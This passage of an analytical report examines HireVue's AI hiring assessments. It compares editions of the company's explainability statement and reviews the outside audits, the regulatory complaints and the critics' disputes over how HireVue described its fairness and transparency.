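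The comparison with SCHUFA is imperfect because SCHUFA scored people for its own business, whereas HireVue says it scores applicants on the employer's instructions. A court might therefore hold the employer responsible for both the score and the rejection. Applicants would still have the right to a human review, but they would have to claim it from the employer.

The EU AI Act requires human oversight whether or not a decision is fully automated. HireVue classes its AI-scored assessments as high-risk under the Act, with itself as the "provider" and employers as "deployers". Providers must design high-risk systems so that people can oversee them. Deployers must assign competent people to do so, and must tell applicants about the system. When the EU adopted the Act in 2024, it set these duties to start on 2 August 2026. In November 2025 the European Commission proposed postponing them for hiring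 systems, until 2 December 2027 at the latest. HireVue's *AI Readiness Guide* gives no dates, so employers need to check which date applies.

### What candidates and employers receive

In the 2022 edition, HireVue promises each candidate a report "setting out their assessment scores" and says its interviews allow clear feedback on where people scored well and badly. The sample report in the appendix provides neither. Its wording for each competency depends on whether the candidate scored low, average or high, but it is always positive and doesn't tell the candidate which. Successful and unsuccessful candidates get the same template. Candidates would have to compare reports to work out how they did.

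HireVue promises less in the 2025 edition, where the report offers candidates "insight into their performance" with no mention of giving them their scores. Feedback that is always positive does not help an applicant decide whether to challenge a result, though there is a case for gentle wording, since a low score can be discouraging and may well be wrong. Neither edition describes showing applicants their transcripts, which would let them spot errors. Applicants in the EU and UK can ask the employer for a copy of their personal data, which should normally include the transcript.

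The 2025 edition improves most on the 2022 edition on the subject of consent. In 2022, HireVue mentioned an "Evaluation Transparency Screen" that employers could switch off, but did not mention a way to refuse AI scoring. The 2025 edition includes the consent statement and the option to be rated by a recruiter instead. If applicants decline AI scoring of the games, the employer relies on parts of the assessment that do not use AI. HireVue's release notes from October 2024 list a "Manual Competency Rating" feature, so the company seems to have built a tool for recruiters' ratings.

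An opt-out makes consent more meaningful, although EU data protection authorities doubt that job applicants can consent freely, given the employer's power over them. The consent statement tells applicants how the hiring team makes the final decision, which could be misleading if the employer automatically rejects low scores. The 2025 edition does not say how many people opt out, whether they do as well as other applicants, or how employers compare a recruiter's rating with a percentile rank. An applicant with a strong accent might sensibly opt out, but would have to find the 2022 edition to learn how much accents can affect transcription.

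HireVue has also changed the settings it recommends to employers. In 2022 it suggested 60 seconds to prepare for each question and one or two retries, but in 2025 it suggested no limit on either. The change should help nervous applicants and people answering in a second language, if employers follow the advice.

Employers can now get a written explanation of a score, a feature the 2025 edition does not cover. In a December product list, HireVue (2025) describes Interview Insights, an add-on that uses Anthropic's Claude to find behaviors from the rating scale in an applicant's answers. For AI-scored interviews, it uses these behaviors to explain the competency ratings. A recruiter will probably find this easier to use than 768 unlabeled numbers. But Claude did not produce the rating, so its explanation may cite a behavior that had little effect on it. Employers should treat the explanation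 as a second reading of the answer. HireVue's deletion experiments come closer to explaining the score itself.

### Mismatches with the AI Readiness Guide

HireVue tells corporate buyers in its 2026 guide that candidates get a personalized feedback report "after every assessment", but the 2025 edition describes the report as a setting that HireVue recommends switching on. Another passage in that edition says that candidates receive a report when they finish, while a sample email offers feedback only on request. The 2026 guide also lists feedback among the configurable settings, so candidates probably get a report only where the employer has left the setting on.

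The satisfaction figures are harder to explain because HireVue describes their source differently in three documents. In the 2022 edition, 80% of candidates enjoyed the experience, 85% thought it reflected well on the employer, 89% said it respected their time, and 70% rated it 9 or 10 out of 10. HireVue based these figures on feedback from 1.5 million people who had taken its "interviews". The 2025 edition repeats the percentages and the 1.5 million, but says these people took "AI-scored assessments". The guide attributes the same percentages to "174+ million" people who completed assessments. It is much more likely that HireVue attached an old survey result to a new count of users than that all four figures stayed the same while the sample grew more than a hundredfold. None of the three documents says how many people HireVue asked, so a reader cannot tell whether satisfied candidates were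 more likely to respond.

The lists of suppliers also differ. HireVue calls Rev.ai its "only supplier of AI components" in the 2025 edition, while the guide also names Anthropic, OpenAI, Google, Zoom, Microsoft, ElevenLabs, Speechace and Pipplet. Newer products account for part of the difference. On 18 June 2026, a year after the 2025 edition took effect, HireVue launched AI Interviewer, which holds spoken interviews with applicants (HireVue, 2026). A later HireVue list of subprocessors (companies that handle customers' data for HireVue) links ElevenLabs only to AI Interviewer. The guide also links Speechace to AI Interviewer, and OpenAI to both AI Interviewer and a tool for designing assessments.

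HireVue's *Approved Subprocessors* (2025), dated six weeks before the 2025 edition, already listed Google for transcription and Pipplet for language tests, both under "Assessments". According to the December 2025 product list, a third party's machine learning models power the language tests. "Only supplier" was therefore too broad for HireVue's assessments as a whole, but probably accurate for AI-scored interviews. According to the same list, those interviews used Rev.ai, and Google transcribed only recorded interviews that the AI did not score.

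## Did outside critics see transparency or reputation management?

Most published criticism of HireVue dates from 2019 to 2021, before the explainability statement first came out in 2022. Those critics were judging the face-scanning product, the AI ethical principles and the publicity around an audit.

### The complaint to the Federal Trade Commission

On 6 November 2019, nine months after HireVue published its principles, EPIC filed a complaint with the Federal Trade Commission (FTC), the US consumer protection agency. EPIC accused HireVue of deceptive and unfair practices.

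The deception charge depended on the meaning of "facial recognition". HireVue denied using facial recognition but said it analyzed applicants' facial expressions and movements. Many people use the term only for software that identifies somebody by their face. EPIC relied on a broader FTC definition, which includes software that analyzes a face to predict expressions or emotions. Under that definition, the denial was false. It is less clear whether the denial misled anybody, since HireVue was open about analyzing faces. HireVue maintained that it had done nothing illegal, according to the Fortune newsletter *HireVue drops facial monitoring amid A.I. algorithm audit* (Kahn, 2021).

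A practice is unfair under US law if it causes substantial harm that consumers cannot reasonably avoid and that its benefits do not outweigh. EPIC argued that applicants were losing job opportunities because of a secret scoring method they could not refuse or challenge. The FTC can also consider "established public policies", and EPIC argued that these included the OECD AI Principles, which the US had endorsed. The principles call for people to be able to understand and contest an AI system's outcome. HireVue's position was weak on this point because it was not giving applicants their scores, but the principles are voluntary and a court might not have given them much weight.

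EPIC overstated how many employers used HireVue's predictive scoring. It said HireVue assessed applicants for more than 700 employers, but that was the company's total number of customers. HireVue's chief executive, Kevin Parker, later told Kahn that only about 20% of customers used the scoring.

In its summary of the complaint, EPIC does not accuse HireVue of breaking its own five principles. A broken public promise can be grounds for a deception charge, but HireVue had mostly promised to try, so a breach would have been hard to prove.

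The FTC does not appear to have taken any public action. EPIC's case page lists no reply, settlement or order. The agency does not have to answer such complaints and usually keeps its investigations confidential, so the lack of a public result does not clear HireVue.

HireVue has since addressed part of EPIC's complaint. The explainability statement describes the general logic of the scoring, and applicants can opt out under the 2025 edition. But EPIC also cited the Universal Guidelines for AI, civil society standards that give people a right to know the factors behind a decision about them. HireVue's feedback to candidates still doesn't meet that standard.

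### The end of facial analysis

HireVue stopped using facial analysis in new assessments in March 2020, according to SHRM, the US association for human resources staff. It announced the change on 12 January 2021. The company said language analysis had improved so much that visual analysis no longer added significant value. Zuloaga told Kahn that nonverbal data contributed about 0.25% of a model's predictive power in most cases, and 4% for jobs with a lot of customer contact. Parker admitted to Wired that public outcry had also played a part.

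Those percentages can be true even though facial movements could account for 29% of a score in 2019. Zuloaga told SHRM that people's faces often align closely with what they are saying, so a model could give facial movements a lot of weight and still predict almost as well without them. But this also means HireVue had been scoring applicants' faces for very little gain in accuracy.

Critics welcomed the decision but not the way HireVue presented it. EPIC (2021) noted that the company would still analyze speech and intonation. Alex Engler, who studied AI hiring at the Brookings Institution, objected in a Fast Company article to HireVue calling the change "proactive" after months of criticism and an FTC complaint. Low (2021) reproduces the article in *The Reason Auditors Are Struggling To Hold AI Accountable*. Parker largely conceded the point about timing, telling VentureBeat that the decision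 followed negative news coverage as well as an internal assessment.

Engler also noticed that the change covered only new assessments. HireVue was removing visual analysis from older models as each came up for its annual review, so some applicants could still have had their faces scored in the meantime.

The dispute also revealed what seems to be the only public objection from the Expert Advisory Board. Suresh Venkatasubramanian, its specialist in algorithmic fairness, resigned in 2019 over HireVue's resistance to dropping video analysis. HireVue dropped the feature the following March, so his objection may have had some effect. The company mentioned the board in its 2021 announcement but, Engler noted, left out the resignation.

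### What ORCAA audited

HireVue announced the end of facial analysis together with the results of an algorithmic audit. It had hired O'Neil Risk Consulting & Algorithmic Auditing (ORCAA), which did the audit in April and May 2020 and wrote an eight-page report that December. ORCAA's founder, the mathematician Cathy O'Neil, wrote *Weapons of Math Destruction*, a well-known book about harmful algorithms.

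ORCAA's *Description of Algorithmic Audit* (2020) covers one use of HireVue's software, in ready-made assessments for early-career applicants, including college students. The models scored eight competencies. The highest-ranked applicants advanced to an in-person interview, the lowest-ranked were rejected, and a human reviewer considered the rest.

ORCAA mostly interviewed people, asking how the system could fail and what that would mean for them. It spoke to several HireVue teams, a customer, an AI fairness researcher, and organizations representing neurodivergent and minority candidates. It mapped their concerns on a grid it calls an Ethical Matrix, and worked with HireVue to choose the most serious ones and plan a response. It also reviewed HireVue's documentation on building and testing its models.

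ORCAA did not examine the code or the training data, according to VentureBeat and The Markup's *Can Auditing Eliminate Bias from Algorithms?*. Zuloaga replied that HireVue had not limited ORCAA's access and had supplied every analysis of the data and models that ORCAA requested. The omission therefore seems to have come from ORCAA's method, but ORCAA still depended on HireVue's numbers.

A deeper audit was possible. HR Brew's *What does an “audit” for bias in automated hiring tech really mean?* describes how computer scientists at Northeastern University spent three months checking the training data of pymetrics, another hiring company, and running test attacks on its system, but did not test whether pymetrics picked good workers. Ryan Carrier, whose organization ForHumanity trains AI auditors, told HR Brew that neither company's report was a real audit, because the field had no independent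 standards, and called such work "a consulting gig".

ORCAA's conclusions were favorable. It found that the models accurately predicted the scores trained reviewers would give, and that HireVue made sure every assessment complied with the main US fair-hiring standard for race, ethnicity, gender and age. According to ORCAA, HireVue would hold back an assessment if its adverse impact was both large enough to matter and statistically significant. If the evidence was partial or inconclusive, HireVue would advise employers not to use the assessment to reject people. This rule is sensible but looser than the 2025 edition's promise that every model must pass all the adverse impact tests.

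The audit also led HireVue to change how it handled short answers. About 5% of videos had too little content to score and went to a human reviewer. The rate differed by ethnicity, mainly because minority candidates more often gave very short answers such as "I don't know". HireVue checked that its training data contained enough short answers, then let the models score them, which closed the gap in review rates. It is unclear whether this helped the candidates, since a model will presumably give "I don't know" a low score and ORCAA does not report what happened to the scores. HireVue was also considering a follow-up such as "Could you say more?", which seems more promising.

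ORCAA reported that HireVue had compared the scores of native and non-native English speakers but had not yet looked at regional accents. ORCAA gave no results, and the transcription error rates HireVue later published do not show how much accents affect scores.

ORCAA stated that it had accepted HireVue's word on which fixes were complete, and had not checked them itself.

### The dispute over "work as advertised"

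In its press release, HireVue (2021) quoted ORCAA as concluding that "[HireVue] assessments work as advertised with regard to fairness and bias issues." In ORCAA's report, the sentence begins "The assessments", which in context means the ones ORCAA had audited. The bracketed word makes the finding sound as if it covers everything HireVue sells.

The release did later say that ORCAA had audited an assessment for early-career candidates, but it called this "a representative use case". HireVue's *Industry leadership*, a post about the audit, also used the word "representative". ORCAA had written that the use case was "not necessarily common or representative" of HireVue's business. It had encouraged HireVue to pick a challenging one because there is more to learn from hard cases.

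Engler accused HireVue of misrepresenting the audit and of being more interested in "favorable press than legitimate introspection". ORCAA's audit did not cover the products that drew the most criticism, such as custom assessments that predict job performance. Engler could not quote the report to prove this, because HireVue made people agree not to share it before downloading it. Readers of the news coverage could therefore see HireVue's favorable quotation, but they had to accept those terms and download the report to see ORCAA's caveat.

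Liz O'Sullivan, a co-founder of Arthur, which sells bias monitoring, called the audit "very thoughtful". But she told The Markup that HireVue had turned it into marketing, and that this undermined the legitimacy of auditing as a whole.

HireVue rejected the criticism. Parker told VentureBeat that the company had not mischaracterized the results. Zuloaga told The Markup that HireVue had been open to a broader audit but ORCAA had asked for a single use case, and that the one they chose had "substantial overlap" with the assessments most candidates took. HireVue also noted that it had published the report and stated its scope.

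Some of this is fair, since few companies were publishing any audit at the time and HireVue may well have used the same competency models for many customers. But Parker also told SHRM that HireVue had "thousands of customized models", which makes it hard to see how one ready-made product could represent them. ORCAA helped choose the use case and expressly declined to call it representative, so Engler was right on the main point.

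HireVue has since dropped the qualification. The 2025 edition describes the audit as a detailed analysis of "our AI technology and algorithms" and repeats the bracketed quotation, but doesn't mention that the audit covered a single use case. A reader has to follow the link to the announcement to learn how narrow the audit was.

Kahn gave the most favorable judgment in the press, writing that HireVue "seems sincere" about addressing bias and had set an example for other companies. Kahn acknowledged that damage control might have been part of the motive, and argued that critics should compare the software with ordinary human hiring, which is often arbitrary too. ORCAA also credited HireVue for volunteering. Engler accepted that the audit might have helped HireVue improve, so the two sides disagreed more about how HireVue used the audit than about whether it was useful.

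### Did the audits confirm "a very high level of fairness"?

In the 2025 edition, HireVue makes that claim about four sets of audits. Of these, ORCAA's has the clearest published findings on fairness, but it covered a single use case, and HireVue has since replaced its language model.

Richard Landers, an industrial-organizational psychologist, next conducted an audit in October 2020. According to the executive summary that HireVue (2020) released, he spent 18 hours in meetings and reviewing documents, tried the interview and all the games, and warned that his conclusions were only as accurate as the information HireVue provided. He mainly examined whether the assessments measure what HireVue says they measure. He concluded that HireVue "reaches or exceeds industry standards" and found no critical weaknesses.

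The summary also fills gaps in the explainability statement. Scores on the cognitive games correlated at 0.51 to 0.67 with conventional tests, and scores on the personality game, Portrait, at 0.50 to 0.75 with an established questionnaire. But Landers noted that Portrait's emotional stability scale seemed to measure extraversion, that HireVue had not validated its impulse control game against any existing measure, and that the human interview raters agreed with one another less than he would have liked.

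On fairness, Landers saw no significant adverse impact in HireVue's tables, but called this "quite unsurprising", since HireVue builds its models to remove it. The tables for interviews also used a lenient pass mark, the 34th percentile, at which about two thirds of applicants pass. Suppose two equally large groups differ by 0.2 standard deviations, which is as large as any gap that Liff and colleagues found at four employers. If scores follow a bell curve, the adverse impact ratios are:

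| Share of applicants who pass | Ratio |
|---|---|
| Top 66% | 0.89 |
| Top 33% | 0.80 |
| Top 10% | 0.70 |

A model can comfortably meet the four-fifths rule at HireVue's pass mark and still fail it for an employer that takes only the top 10%. Landers recommended a separate adverse impact study for each customer's applicants, which HireVue can do only with the customer's demographic data.

A "traditional audit firm", which HireVue does not name, reviewed the company's consulting procedures and design controls. It found that HireVue exceeded the standards in eight of ten areas and met them in the other two. HireVue calls this a "90% achievement rate", apparently counting each "met" as half a point. The firm wanted better records of customers' approvals and better links to outside databases of job requirements. HireVue says it has since made both changes, though neither has much to do with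 fairness to applicants.

The last item is bias auditing, done continuously by HireVue's own staff and annually by outside parties. In the statement, HireVue doesn't name the outside parties or give any results. DCI Consulting Group began one such audit in January 2023, testing HireVue's algorithms under New York City's law on automated hiring tools. HireVue said the audit would cover race, gender and combinations of the two, across several job levels and uses. That is much closer to a real test of fairness than the procedural review, although it leaves out age and disability.

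"Confirmed a very high level of fairness" is therefore too strong, because the findings HireVue reports in the statement support only the claim that two outside reviewers found no serious adverse impact problem in the evidence HireVue gave them in 2020.

### What the Information Commissioner's Office did

HireVue announced the 2022 edition of its AI explainability statement with the line "Reviewed by the UK’s Information Commissioner’s Office (ICO)". Zuloaga (2022), in *Hirevue’s AI Explainability Statement, An HR industry first*, lists the ICO among several groups that took part in a year of reviews and revisions. Neither the announcement nor Zuloaga's post quotes the ICO, and no ICO comment on the statement appears to be public.

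The best clue comes from the earlier case of Healthily, a symptom-checking app that had published an explainability statement with help from the same consultancy, law firm and barrister. Simmons & Simmons' *Simmons advises on world’s first AI Explainability Statement* quotes the ICO as saying that it had given Healthily feedback, which the final text reflected, and that it welcomed the publication as an example of how to apply its guidance on explaining AI decisions. The Global Legal Post's *Simmons & Simmons and Fountain Court advise on 'world first' AI explainability statement* likewise reports that Healthily submitted its statement "for review and comments".

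The ICO probably did something similar for HireVue. A regulator's comments are useful and may well have made the document clearer, but there is no sign that the ICO tested the models or certified that their use is lawful. "Reviewed" is probably accurate, although many readers will take it to mean "approved". HireVue links the review to the 2022 edition, so the review does not cover the models HireVue described later.

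### Scholarship and later complaints

Two academic studies examined HireVue's public claims before the statement existed. In *Mitigating Bias in Algorithmic Hiring* (2019), Raghavan, Barocas and colleagues compared what HireVue and other vendors of hiring assessments had disclosed about building and validating their products. One of the researchers' concerns was that a model can satisfy the four-fifths rule and still be less accurate for some groups than for others. HireVue says in the statement's 2025 edition that it checks for this, but the main text gives no accuracy figures by group.

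Javier Sánchez-Monedero, Lina Dencik and Lilian Edwards used public documents to study HireVue, pymetrics and Applied in *What does it mean to 'solve' the problem of discrimination in hiring?* (2020). They questioned whether methods designed around US law would satisfy UK equality and data protection law. HireVue's explainability statement addresses European data protection law but still relies heavily on the US four-fifths rule.

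Engler later argued in Brookings' *Auditing employment algorithms for discrimination* that audits will not produce accountability without clear standards and a regulator to enforce them. Jacob Appel, ORCAA's chief strategist, had told VentureBeat much the same about the HireVue dispute. He suggested making companies disclose audits of their algorithms the way listed companies disclose their accounts.

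The explainability statement has attracted much less comment. Information Age's *HireVue launches AI Explainability Statement for HR assessments* relayed the company's announcement. The praise in that announcement came from Best Practice AI, which had helped prepare the statement. Sheard's study of hiring algorithms, which almost certainly drew on the 2022 edition, is a rare case of an outside researcher using the statement critically. HireVue deserves some credit for publishing the figures.

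In a March 2025 complaint, the American Civil Liberties Union accused Intuit and HireVue of discriminating against a Deaf Indigenous woman whom Intuit had turned down for a promotion after a HireVue interview. According to the complaint, Intuit had refused her request for human captioning. HireVue replied that Intuit had not used its AI scoring in that interview. If so, the case is not evidence about the scoring models, but it still concerns how applicants get accommodations. In the 2025 edition of its statement, published three months later, HireVue says that the employer decides on such requests and that this is "outside of HireVue’s control". A button in its sample notice relaxes the time limits, but applicants who need anything else, such as captions, have to contact the employer.
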